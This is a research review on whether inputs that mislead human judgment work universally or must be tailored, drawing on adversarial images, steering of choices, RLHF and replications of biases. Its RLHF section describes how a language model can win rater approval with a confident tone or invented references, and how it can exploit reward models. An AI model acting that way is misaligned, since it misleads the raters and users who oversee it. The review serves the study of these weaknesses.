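# Universal versus personalized exploits of human judgment

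## What "universal" and "personalized" mean for inputs that mislead people

An exploit of human judgment is an input that moves a person's judgment away from what the evidence before them supports. The input can be a picture, a sentence, a phone call or a conversation that lasts weeks. A universal exploit is one fixed input that misleads most people in a population. A personalized exploit works only after somebody has tailored it to its recipient, using what they know of that person's age, politics, worries or habits. An exploit transfers if it works on one person or group and then on another.

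Psychologists, political scientists, advertisers and fraud investigators have all gathered evidence that bears on how well exploits of people transfer, though few of them use the word "transfer". The term comes from machine learning, as does the most exact definition of "universal", which computer vision researchers wrote for inputs that mislead image classifiers.

### Universal adversarial perturbations

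An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives out a label, such as "teapot". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that makes the classifier give a different label. At first researchers computed these perturbations for one picture at a time, and a new picture meant a new computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would work on nearly any picture. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x, and v for the perturbation. Then v is universal if it meets two conditions:

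1. It is small: its size ‖v‖ does not exceed a limit ξ.
2. It works on most pictures: for a picture x drawn at random, the probability that k(x + v) differs from k(x) is at least 1 − δ.

In one version of the test, no pixel value could change by more than 10, where the maximum in an average picture is about 250. A person looking at the result sees almost nothing wrong, though experiments on people would have to test whether such changes still sway them. The algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of 10,000 pictures. Whenever the current v fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then shrinks the total back to the limit. It stops once v changes the labels of enough pictures in the set.

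The team then added the finished perturbation to 50,000 pictures not used in the search. Across six networks, it changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of them. In a separate test on one of the networks, a random perturbation of comparable size changed about 10% of the labels. A perturbation computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still changed more than 30% of the labels in the test set. Retraining did not help much. After one network was trained on perturbed pictures, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%, and after another round of training the rate was 80.0%.

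According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a single change can make a classifier mislabel many pictures because the smallest changes that alter the labels of very different pictures point in similar directions. If universal exploits of people exist, they would presumably also depend on a weakness that many minds share.

"Fooled" here means only that the perturbation changed the network's label for a picture, so a change from a wrong label to the right one also counts.

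### Across images and across networks

The researchers measured all the rates above by applying each perturbation to the network they had computed it for. They also tried each one on the five other networks.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Lowest rate on another network | Highest rate on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% |
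| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% | 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% |

The paper calls these perturbations "doubly universal" because they work across both pictures and networks. A perturbation made for one network fools that network on 78 to 94% of new pictures, and fools other networks on 39 to 74%. The rate for other networks depends on the pair. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two versions of one design, are fooled by each other's perturbations about 73% of the time, while the perturbation made for GoogLeNet stays below 50% on every other network.

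For human beings, a network corresponds to a person and a picture corresponds to a topic. An input is universal across people if it misleads many of them, and a trick is universal across topics if it misleads the same person on many questions. Either can occur without the other. A false rumor about the local hospital may mislead most of a town about the hospital but about nothing else. A man who believes whatever his brother tells him can be misled the same way on every subject, but the trick won't work on his neighbors. A universal exploit, as defined above, is universal across people. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of the machine literature, makes a similar distinction by treating transfer across models, datasets and domains as separate problems.

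How far an exploit transfers also depends on how hard someone searched for one that transfers. The 2016 perturbations each came from a search on a single network. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, searched on many CLIP encoders at once, which are networks that learn to match pictures with text. At each step, the search concentrated on the encoders that the perturbation had so far fooled least. They then tested the result on nine encoders not used in the search. Average success was 48.4% after a search on one encoder, 69.2% after 16, 73.6% after 32 and 75.6% after 64. These figures measure the share of normal performance that the encoder loses, so they are not directly comparable with the 2016 fooling rates. But the increase suggests that the low numbers in the older table understate what a determined attacker could do. Experiments on people may also understate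 this when a researcher writes one message, tries it once on everybody and reports how many people it influenced.

The comparison between networks and people breaks down in a few places. Nobody has a measure of message size comparable to ξ, so "small input, large effect" has no exact human counterpart. A person may also respond differently to the same message the second time, whereas a classifier always gives the same picture the same label. And once a person has read one message, they cannot read the next as if they hadn't.

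### The parts of a shift

Suppose that a person rates their agreement with some claim on a scale from 0 to 100. Their shift is the difference, in percentage points, between the rating they give after a message and the rating they would have given without it. For any person and any message it can be written as a sum:

shift = average + general susceptibility + message strength + match effect + noise

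The average covers all people and all messages. General susceptibility is how much further than average a person is moved by messages in general. Message strength is how much further than average a message moves people in general. The match effect is the part of a particular message's effect on a particular person that the other three terms don't predict. Noise is whatever would differ if the same encounter could be repeated. An input with a high average effect and little variation between people is close to a universal exploit, while tailoring depends on the match effect.

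Such splits are common in the study of judgment. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) separates the effects of an argument and its speaker from those of the audience, much as test theory separates a question's difficulty from a pupil's ability. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, applied a similar split to first impressions. For each trait, about 30 people heard 84 recorded voices twice each and rated them on that trait. Ratings of gender, age and health depended more on differences between voices that listeners agreed on than on listeners' personal responses to particular voices. For trustworthiness, competence, friendliness, dominance and attractiveness, the two mattered about equally. The study measured ratings rather than shifts in judgment, and nobody in it was trying to mislead anyone,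 but the results make it plausible that match effects are sometimes as large as the effects people share.

The repetition in that design matters because no analysis can separate the match effect from noise if each person sees each message only once. Drug trials have the same problem. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* points out that one can distinguish a patient's individual response to a treatment from other variation only by giving the same patient the treatments repeatedly. Persuasion experiments can rarely do this, because the first reading of an argument affects how people respond to the second. Experimenters therefore tend to compare groups, for example by testing whether older people respond better to one message and younger people to another. This approach misses individual differences that don't correlate with any recorded attribute.

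The terms also go by other names. In their 2021 book on noise, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "level noise" for differences in how severe judges are overall, and "pattern noise" for differences in how particular judges respond to particular cases, which is close to the match effect. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, applied these ideas to people who label test questions for AI systems. Their first formula for pattern noise takes the spread of the average labels across questions. It gives 0.49 when everyone agrees perfectly that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, so it measures how much the sentences differ rather than the match effect. They notice this problem and propose using the spread across questions of the disagreement on each. That formula has a gap too, because it gives zero whenever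 people disagree equally about every question. Whether a published figure for "pattern noise" is evidence for personal differences therefore depends on its formula.

### The gain from tailoring

Whoever sends messages has an alternative to tailoring, which is to find the message with the largest average effect and send it to everybody. This best single message is the proper comparison. The gain from tailoring is

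gain = (average over people of each person's largest shift) − (average shift from the best single message)

Take two people and two messages, and leave noise aside.

| | Message A | Message B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Giving each person their best message yields an average shift of 8, and so does sending A to both, so the gain from personalizing is 0. Every number in the table is explained by Ana being more susceptible than Ben and A being stronger than B.

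| | Message A | Message B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Here the best single message yields 6 and tailoring yields 10, a gain of 4. Ana and Ben are equally susceptible, the messages are equally strong, and the match between person and message raises or lowers the effect by 4 points. The overall average is 6 in both tables, so readers of a study that reported only this average could not tell whether tailoring adds nothing or increases the effect by two thirds.

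Match effects do not guarantee a gain either. If Ana's shifts in the first table were 10 and 4 and Ben's were 6 and 4, the average would still be 6 and there would be match effects of 1 point. But A would still be the better choice for both people, so the gain would still be 0. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022) use the same formula to make this point about treatments for depression in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* They add that if the outcome is yes or no, a trial's average results are always compatible with no gain from individualizing treatment.

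Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, work out how large the gain should be. In their model each person's responses to two messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the responses of one person to both messages have correlation ρ. Let D be the difference in average strength between the messages and let τ = σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Then

gain = τ·φ(D/τ) − D·[1 − Φ(D/τ)]

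where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left. With σ at 10 points and two equally strong messages, this comes to 5.6 points if the responses are uncorrelated and 1.8 if the correlation is 0.9. If one of the messages is also 10 points stronger than the other, the 1.8 shrinks to 0.02. A high correlation means that the same people respond to everything, which is general susceptibility, and susceptibility drops out of the gain because it raises a person's shift equally under every message. People can differ enormously in how gullible they are and still leave nothing for tailoring to exploit.

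Real senders do worse than the formula, because they must guess each person's best message from recorded attributes. In two large trials of text messages that encouraged flu vaccination, Shchetkina and Berman found that choosing among about twenty messages person by person beat the best single message by 4% in one trial and 18% in the other. They attributed much of the difference to better records in the second trial, which included each patient's vaccination history. Noise, by contrast, leads to overstating the gain from personalizing. An analyst who selects each person's largest measured shift will include chance errors in a message's favor along with real effects, and will find a false gain even where every message works equally well on everyone.

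### Raters, reward models and training on human feedback

The question of transfer matters in practice when training language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read a model's outputs, often two answers to the same question, and mark the one they prefer. People are too slow to judge all the outputs training requires, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

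This procedure rewards approval. If a confident tone or an invented reference wins approval from a rater who cannot check the claim, training will make both more common. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns mostly what the raters have in common, so a trick with high message strength, which works on nearly all of them, earns its full reward, while tricks that depend on a match with one rater partly cancel out. How much a varied panel can protect therefore depends partly on how well tricks transfer between raters. The reward model is also a network with exploits of its own, and an answer can score highly with it and please no human reader.

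### Movement and error

An exploit, by definition, leads people into error, but persuasion experiments mostly measure how much people's views or behavior shift. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies whose outcomes include attitude change, policy support, intentions, compliance with a request and how effective readers thought the message was. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compares people's average attitudes after talking with an AI system, adjusting for their earlier attitudes. None of these outcomes shows whether a participant ended up closer to or further from what the evidence supports.

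Sometimes persuasion makes people's beliefs more accurate. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 discussed participants' own conspiracy beliefs with them and weakened those beliefs by about 21%, an effect that lasted at least two months. The tailored input caused a large shift, but it corrected people instead of misleading them, so it was the opposite of an exploit. To show that an input caused an error, an experimenter needs a standard that does not depend on the participant's opinion, such as a question with a known answer, or two wordings of the same facts that should lead to the same judgment. There is seldom such a standard for opinions on taxes or immigration.

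Persuasion studies can still show whether messages move different people alike, but applying their results to misleading messages assumes that false claims transfer across people in the same way as true ones. That assumption may be wrong, because people who know the relevant facts can resist a false claim, and people vary a great deal in which facts they know. Deception could well have larger match effects than honest argument as a result.

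## Experiments with machine-generated images and choice tasks

Images are convenient for looking for universal exploits of people because they can have clear correct labels, such as "spider" for a photograph of a spider. Researchers also already know how to compute perturbations that make a neural network misclassify such a photograph. This computation requires the network's internal settings, and nobody has those for a human brain. Experimenters therefore compute the perturbations on networks, show the altered images to people, and test whether people make the same error.

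### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on photographs from six categories, paired as cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they searched for a perturbation that made all ten of the networks they used classify it as the other member of its pair. No pixel value changed by more than 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is enough for a viewer to notice. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to cut short further processing. The participant then pressed one of two buttons.

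Any perturbation can make a picture harder to recognize, so the team had to test whether theirs misled people or only hindered them. In one control, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but destroys its fit with the photograph. People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on these controls. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. They might see an airplane, perturbed toward "dog" with a slightly larger change of up to 40, and choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs, they picked the perturbation's target category more often than chance. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in errors over the upside-down controls at 4 to 9 percentage points. Their first experiment has the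 same perturbation size and the same number of participants for each pair as the 2018 one, so it looks like a second analysis of the same data and shouldn't count as a replication.

These figures are averages over all participants, but Elsayed and colleagues also counted individuals. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on the upside-down controls, as were 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. That is 61 of 91 cases, compared with about half if the perturbation had no effect. The other 30 may also have been misled. For someone who answers 50 trials of each kind with 80% accuracy, the gap between the two kinds varies by about 8 points by chance alone, which is as large as the effect. The counts are therefore compatible with everyone being slightly misled, or with some people being misled and others not at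 all.

The bias toward the intended category appeared in people's quick answers but not reliably in their slow ones, and most of the pictures did not fool people with unlimited viewing time. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat and dog task without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers concede that some of the effect may come from the perturbation hiding useful detail.

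### Smaller changes and unlimited time

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues shrank the changes to between 2 and 16 on the same scale. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side for as long as they wanted and chose the one that looked more like some category. In the strictest of three designs, both versions were perturbed. One version of an omelet might be perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and the question alternated between which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Because both questions used the same pictures, a general preference for the sharper version could not produce the result.

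Nearly 400 people took part in each design. On average, they chose the version that the networks favored about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest changes in the strictest design, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used in the search made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. How strongly a picture swayed that kind of outside network was only weakly related to how strongly it swayed people, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

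We can infer almost nothing about individuals from the 52% figure. At the smallest size, the average bias was about 0.18 times the spread of the participants' scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of people scored above chance and 43% below it. Much of that spread must be noise, so the 43% were not necessarily immune, but the effect could still come from a minority. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weak for any individual and still reliable across a population. They did not record age or sex, so they could not check whether the effect varied with either.

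Comparing pictures gives better evidence for transfer than comparing people. Some pictures swayed separate groups of participants, which is a sign of message strength. But it is doubtful whether these pictures are exploits, because there is no right answer to which of two omelets looks more like a cat. People also made few errors when asked to identify a single perturbed picture, even with changes of 16.

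### Searching with robustified networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by changing the network that guides the search. They used "robustified" networks, which developers train on correctly labeled perturbed pictures until small perturbations have much less effect. To change such a network's classification, a perturbation probably has to alter something more substantial than faint pixel patterns, which may be why it also affects people.

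The pictures showed animals from nine categories, including dogs, frogs, crabs and insects. Online workers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose among the nine. The researchers capped the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at 30. Each picture has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, as is common, a perturbation of size 30 spread evenly changes each value by about 0.08, or 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. The changes were therefore of roughly the same order as in the 2018 experiment.

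At that size, about 90% of answers no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When the search aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network and blending in a real photograph of the intended animal both had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds hardly changed how often people abandoned the original category. People were still harder to fool than networks, typically needing a perturbation about twice as large as a second robustified network did.

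Gaziv and colleagues pooled the answers of all their raters, so their 90% figure is also a group average. But an average this high limits how much individuals can differ. If every rater answered the same number of trials, at least four in five must have abandoned the original category on more than half of theirs. With fewer, the average would be below 90% even if those raters abandoned it every time and the rest did so on half their trials. These pictures come close to universal exploits across people, and the search used no data on any human being. However, each perturbation was made for one photograph, and nobody has shown people a counterpart to the single perturbation that fools a network on most pictures.

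It is unclear whether the raters were wrong. The researchers counted any answer that differed from the original photograph's label as an error, but a photograph of a frog with enough dog painted faintly into it may simply be a picture that contains a dog. When the same method started from random noise, which shows no animal, people chose the intended animal 70% of the time, so the method can evidently draw animals as well as disguise them. Elsayed and colleagues had stronger evidence that they had fooled people, because their pictures looked like the original category again once people had time to look, but their effect was far smaller.

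How well perturbations transferred from machines to people depended heavily on which network guided the search for them. Perturbations of the same size had almost no effect with one network and changed nine answers in ten with another. Failing to mislead people with pictures from one network is therefore weak evidence that people are hard to mislead.

### Networks tuned to one person

The experiments above all used pictures made without regard to who would see them. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make pictures that two particular people would disagree about, using a method they call Boundary Alignment Manipulation.

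They began by generating 20,000 images of handwritten digits that are ambiguous to networks. For half, they steered an image generator toward pictures that one network rated as equally likely to be, say, a 3 or a 7. For the other half, they steered it toward pictures that one network confidently labeled 3 and another confidently labeled 7. The generator had learned from real handwriting, so the results still looked like digits.

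Then 400 people labeled 500 images each, with no time limit. The researchers dropped 154 people who did badly on easy check images. That left 246 participants, 116,715 trials and 19,943 images, or about six answers per image. The images were meant to divide people, but the answers to nearly half of them were close to unanimous. The researchers counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together drew at least 80% of the answers and each drew at least 10%. More than 35% of images met this standard for pairs such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, but fewer than 3% did for 1 and 8.

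The researchers next trained networks to predict the answers. The base network had learned only from ordinary handwritten digits. A group network also learned from everyone's answers to the ambiguous images, and an individual network then trained further with extra weight on one person's answers. On images held back from training, the group network was about 20 points more accurate than the base network, and tuning to the individual added about 5 more. The individual network beat the group network for 241 people and did slightly worse for 5. Most of the advantage came from images on which people disagreed.

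Of the image results, this one holds most clearly for individual people. Noise in a person's past answers does not help predict their answers to new images, so the networks must have learned something stable about how each person reads digits, possibly just a habit of calling ambiguous shapes a 9.

A follow-up study on faces shows why 20 against 5 should not be read as the ratio of shared to personal perception. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, generated 1,678 faces that a network classed as ambiguous between two emotions, such as fear and surprise. They showed each face for 200 milliseconds, asked people to choose among six emotions, and kept 22,450 answers from 66 of their 100 participants. They then tuned three different networks to those answers. The table compares their results with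 those of Wei and colleagues, who also repeated their own procedure with generated pictures of animals.

| Images and network | Gain from tuning to the group | Further gain from tuning to the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (Wei and colleagues) | about 20 points | about 5 points |
| Animals (Wei and colleagues) | about 4 | about 2 |
| Faces, CLIP (Deng and colleagues) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Faces, DAN (Deng and colleagues) | 14 | 3.5 |
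| Faces, ResEmoNet (Deng and colleagues) | 35 | 1 |

For the same faces and the same people, the gain from group tuning ranges from 5 to 35 points. This gain reflects how poorly each network did at the start at least as much as what people have in common. The individual gain is small but present in every row. It probably underestimates personal differences, because each network had only a few hundred of its person's answers to learn from. Neither team planned to show people the same image twice, so nobody knows how consistent each participant's answers were, and therefore how well any network could have predicted them.

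### Making two people disagree

Deng and colleagues predicted people's answers but did not try to mislead them. Wei and colleagues went further in a laboratory experiment with 18 participants, divided into six groups of three. They paired each member of a group with the other two, which gave 18 pairs. Each person first labeled 500 ambiguous images from the existing set, and the researchers tuned a network to each person's answers. For each pair, they then generated about 180 new images, steering one person's network toward one digit and the other's toward another. A trial succeeded if both people chose one of the two intended digits and their choices differed.

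The success rate was 3 percentage points higher than for the first-round images, which the researchers had not tailored to anyone. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by 12 points. This share should be close to 50% for untailored images, since nothing determines which person will say which digit, so tailoring presumably raised it to about 62%.

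Suppose, for illustration, that two people split in the required way on 20% of the untailored images. Half of those splits, or 10% of all images, would go in the intended direction by chance. After tailoring, they would split on 23% of the images, and 62% of those splits, or about 14% of all images, would go in the intended direction. Tailoring images to both people's earlier answers would therefore produce the intended disagreement on about 4 more images in every hundred.

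The 12-point improvement is better evidence of personalization than the 3-point one. The 3 points could come from a better supply of ambiguous images, and ruling that out would require a comparison with images tailored to some other pair. The 12 points are harder to explain this way, because an image that is merely ambiguous gives no reason for Ana to say 3 and Ben to say 7 instead of the reverse. Match effects therefore exist even in a task as basic as reading a digit, and a machine can find and use them, though so far only to a small extent and only where people were already inclined to disagree.

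There may also be exploits that work on a type of person. Wei and colleagues used each participant's network to predict everybody else's answers, and the 246 participants fell into eight clusters. The networks predicted people in their own cluster better than people outside it, but this is weaker evidence for types because the researchers had formed the clusters from those same predictions. If such types exist, an attacker could make one version of an image for each type without studying every individual.

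### Adversaries that react to each choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied inputs that change as the person responds, unlike a fixed image. They modeled how people choose with recurrent neural networks, which are suited to sequences. From these models, they built adversaries, programs that steer a player's choices toward a pattern the designers want. They tested the adversaries on people in three simple tasks, which involved choosing repeatedly between options that sometimes paid a reward, holding back a response when given a signal (response inhibition), and making social decisions. They report that the adversaries succeeded in all three.

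In the reward task, the software fetched the rewards before each choice, so they could depend on everything the player had done so far. A made-up example shows how this helps the adversary. Suppose it must assign equal numbers of rewards to the left and the right, and its goal is to make players prefer the left. Ana starts on the left, so the adversary rewards her there immediately. Once choosing the left is a habit, it places the right-hand rewards on turns when she is unlikely to choose the right, and she never collects them. Ben starts on the right, so the adversary gives him nothing until he tries the left, and then rewards him. Both come to prefer the left, although the two sides offered the same number of rewards.

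The adversary followed the same policy with Ana and Ben, although they received different sequences of rewards. A policy is a rule that determines the next move from everything that has happened so far. If h is the history of a player's choices and rewards and π is the policy, the next input is π(h). Two players' histories differ as soon as they make different choices, even though π is the same for everyone.

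Such an adversary therefore combines features of universal and personalized exploits. Its designers build it once for everybody, and it needs no record of the player's age, politics or past behavior, but it adapts its input to the player's choices during the game. Its policy for reacting to those choices transfers from person to person to the extent that people learn from rewards in similar ways. An attacker with a good policy could thus have many of the advantages of tailoring without first collecting information about anyone.

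An experimenter could measure how much the reacting adds by giving Ben the exact sequence of rewards the adversary had produced for Ana. Any remaining shift would come from the sequence itself, and whatever shift was lost would have come from reacting to Ben. The toughest comparison would be with the best fixed sequence anyone could find, which is the counterpart of the best single message.

### From laboratory tasks to considered judgment

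Most of the images in these experiments were either shown for a fraction of a second or ambiguous, and the 2018 pictures lost most of their effect when people had time to look at them. The image tasks also made people pick from a short list, so nobody could answer that they weren't sure. In the choice tasks, people had little to go on except the outcomes of their previous moves. Someone deciding whether to believe a news report, by contrast, can reread it, look up a claim or ask a friend.

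The tasks also leave out most of what people disagree about. Adults with normal eyesight recognize cats in much the same way but differ in what they know and whom they trust, so altered photographs of animals are a poor guide to how well a false claim would transfer from one person to another. The small gains from tailoring images of digits to individuals could be equally misleading, because a sender who knows a person's beliefs and loyalties has much more to work with than a network given a few hundred of their answers about handwriting.

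## Multi-site replications of judgment biases

Psychologists have found many small changes in wording that shift people's judgments about numbers, risks and opinions. Tests of these changes are closer to everyday judgment than tests with altered photographs, because what people know and whom they trust can affect their answers. Most original experiments tested one group of people in one place. Since 2013, large teams have run the same tests on dozens of groups, so we can check whether a change that biases one group also biases the others, and by how much.

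### One protocol at many sites

In a multi-site replication, every site gives its participants the same materials, translated where necessary, and the organizers analyze all the results the same way. Each site randomly assigns participants to see one of two versions of a question. The effect is the difference between the two groups' answers. Researchers often report it as Cohen's d, which divides that difference by the typical spread of individual answers within a group.

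Measured effects would differ between sites even if the true effect were the same everywhere, because each site tests only a sample of people. The analysis has to separate this sampling error from heterogeneity, which is variation in the true size of the effect. Let σ be the typical sampling error of one site's result. Three measures of heterogeneity are common:

- τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across sites. If a bias averages 20 points and τ is 5, about two thirds of sites have true effects between 15 and 25.
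- I² = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the share of the variance in measured effects that comes from true differences.
- H = √((τ² + σ²)/σ²) is how many times wider the measured effects spread than sampling error alone would spread them. It is 1 when the true effects are identical.

By convention, I² values of 25%, 50% and 75% mark small, medium and large heterogeneity (H values of 1.15, 1.41 and 2). But both measures depend on sample size. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020) point out in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* that tripling every sample raises I² from 25% to 50% with no change in the true effects. Comparing τ with the average effect is more useful for judging transfer. A τ of 5 points hardly matters for a bias that averages 40 points, but with the same τ, a bias that averages 5 points would reverse at about one site in six.

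### Anchoring and framing

Many Labs 1, the first large project of this kind, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014, *Investigating variation in replicability*). Of its 36 samples, 25 came from the United States and 11 from other countries, including Brazil, Malaysia, Poland and Turkey.

One of the effects was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes a classic example. People first said whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than either 70 or 2,000 miles, and then estimated its length. The median estimate was 300 miles with the low anchor and 1,500 miles with the high one. Many Labs 1 used four other quantities, each with a low or a high anchor.

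Another was framing. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Half the participants instead read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first program. People tend to take the certain option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths. The facts are the same in both versions, so anyone whose choice depends on the wording is making an error.

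| Question | Average effect (d) | Samples with a statistically significant effect | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: babies born per day in the US | 2.42 | 36 of 36 | 40% |
| Anchoring: height of Mount Everest | 2.23 | 36 of 36 | 75% |
| Anchoring: population of Chicago | 1.79 | 36 of 36 | 91% |
| Anchoring: distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 | 36 of 36 | 64% |
| Framing: disease problem | 0.60 | 31 of 36 | 0% |

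The framing effect transferred about as well as such a design can show. If the true effect were 0.60 everywhere, an experiment on 100 people would reach statistical significance about 85% of the time, so chance alone would lead about five experiments in 36 to fail to reach significance, and five did. The effect was also no different in the United States than elsewhere.

Anchoring looks far less uniform, with an I² of up to 91%, but it worked in every sample. Klein and colleagues' confidence interval for the Chicago question implies that the 36 measured effects had a standard deviation of about 0.5 around a simple average of 2.05. A site two standard deviations below that average would still show an effect of about 1.1, nearly twice the framing effect. I² can therefore be high even when an input misleads every group, because it misleads some groups more than others.

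Klein and colleagues suggest that participants' knowledge of Everest, Chicago and the distance to New York differed between sites. Someone who already knows the height of Everest has little reason to rely on an anchor. The anchoring results also may not show errors in judgment, because participants received the anchor as information, and a person with no idea how many people live in Chicago may sensibly take it as a clue.

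In another test, participants rated their agreement with a remark in praise of "a little rebellion", which the researchers attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. People agreed more when they thought it was Washington's. The effect was modest (d = 0.32), varied across samples (I² = 52%), and tended to be stronger in American ones. It depends on how people feel about the two men, so it is no surprise that it varied more than the effect in the disease problem.

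About 75% of the variation in effect sizes across the project depended on which effect a site tested, and only about 0.5% on which site tested it. In the terms used earlier for individuals, the inputs differed greatly in strength, but the sites barely differed in general susceptibility.

### Larger collections of effects

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018), a larger follow-up project, repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. It tested each finding in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings replicated by the usual standard of significance. The median effect size was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Heterogeneity was significant for 11 findings. The value of τ was above 0.20 for one finding and around 0.10 for eight others.

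Reviews of many such projects found similar results. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues analyzed 68 effects from 13 multi-site projects and found no significant heterogeneity in 48 of them. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, examined 70 effects from 13 papers. The median H was 1.08, and only 4 effects had an H above 2, though the highest was 3.91. For the 46 effects measured as Cohen's d, the median τ was 0.06. The two reviews include some of the same projects, so they are not independent confirmations.

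These medians make strong exploits look more uniform than they are. Many of the effects in these collections are close to zero, and an input that has no effect anywhere will show no variation between sites. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found that heterogeneity rises strongly with the size of the average effect, and in *Many Labs 2* the findings with significant heterogeneity were mostly the largest ones. An input that misleads people badly should therefore vary in strength from group to group. In Many Labs 1, though, the four anchoring effects were large enough to reach statistical significance in every sample despite this variation.

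### Low power and similar samples

A test can also miss heterogeneity that exists. The projects that Olsson-Collentine and colleagues reviewed had, on average, only a 43% chance of detecting small heterogeneity, though they had a good chance of detecting medium or large heterogeneity. The 48 non-significant results are therefore good evidence against large differences between sites but poor evidence against small ones.

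Differences between cultures are harder still to detect if the samples come from similar cultures. The Many Labs 2 team compared countries that were more and less "WEIRD", short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and found little difference. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a group that includes the researchers who coined the term, object to this comparison on several grounds:

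- Americans made up 39% of the participants.
- All the samples came from universities or from Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks, so even participants in poorer countries were probably well educated.
- The analysis assigned people the culture of the country where the site was, wherever they came from.
- It split countries into just two groups, which put Chile with Germany and Sweden but apart from Uruguay.
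- Nobody had chosen the 28 findings because theory predicted that they would vary by culture.

Their simulations of such a project showed low power to detect cultural differences. But when they reanalyzed the data with better measures of cultural distance, the estimated differences grew only slightly and the conclusions hardly changed. The dispute is therefore about people the project did not sample. Its data support transfer among students and online workers in many countries, but provide little evidence about farmers, the elderly or people who never went to school.

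Goldberg and van der Linden raise a different objection in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*. They argue that even the heterogeneity Many Labs 2 did find matters for whether a finding replicates, and that researchers should consider how historical, political or cultural circumstances affect a result.

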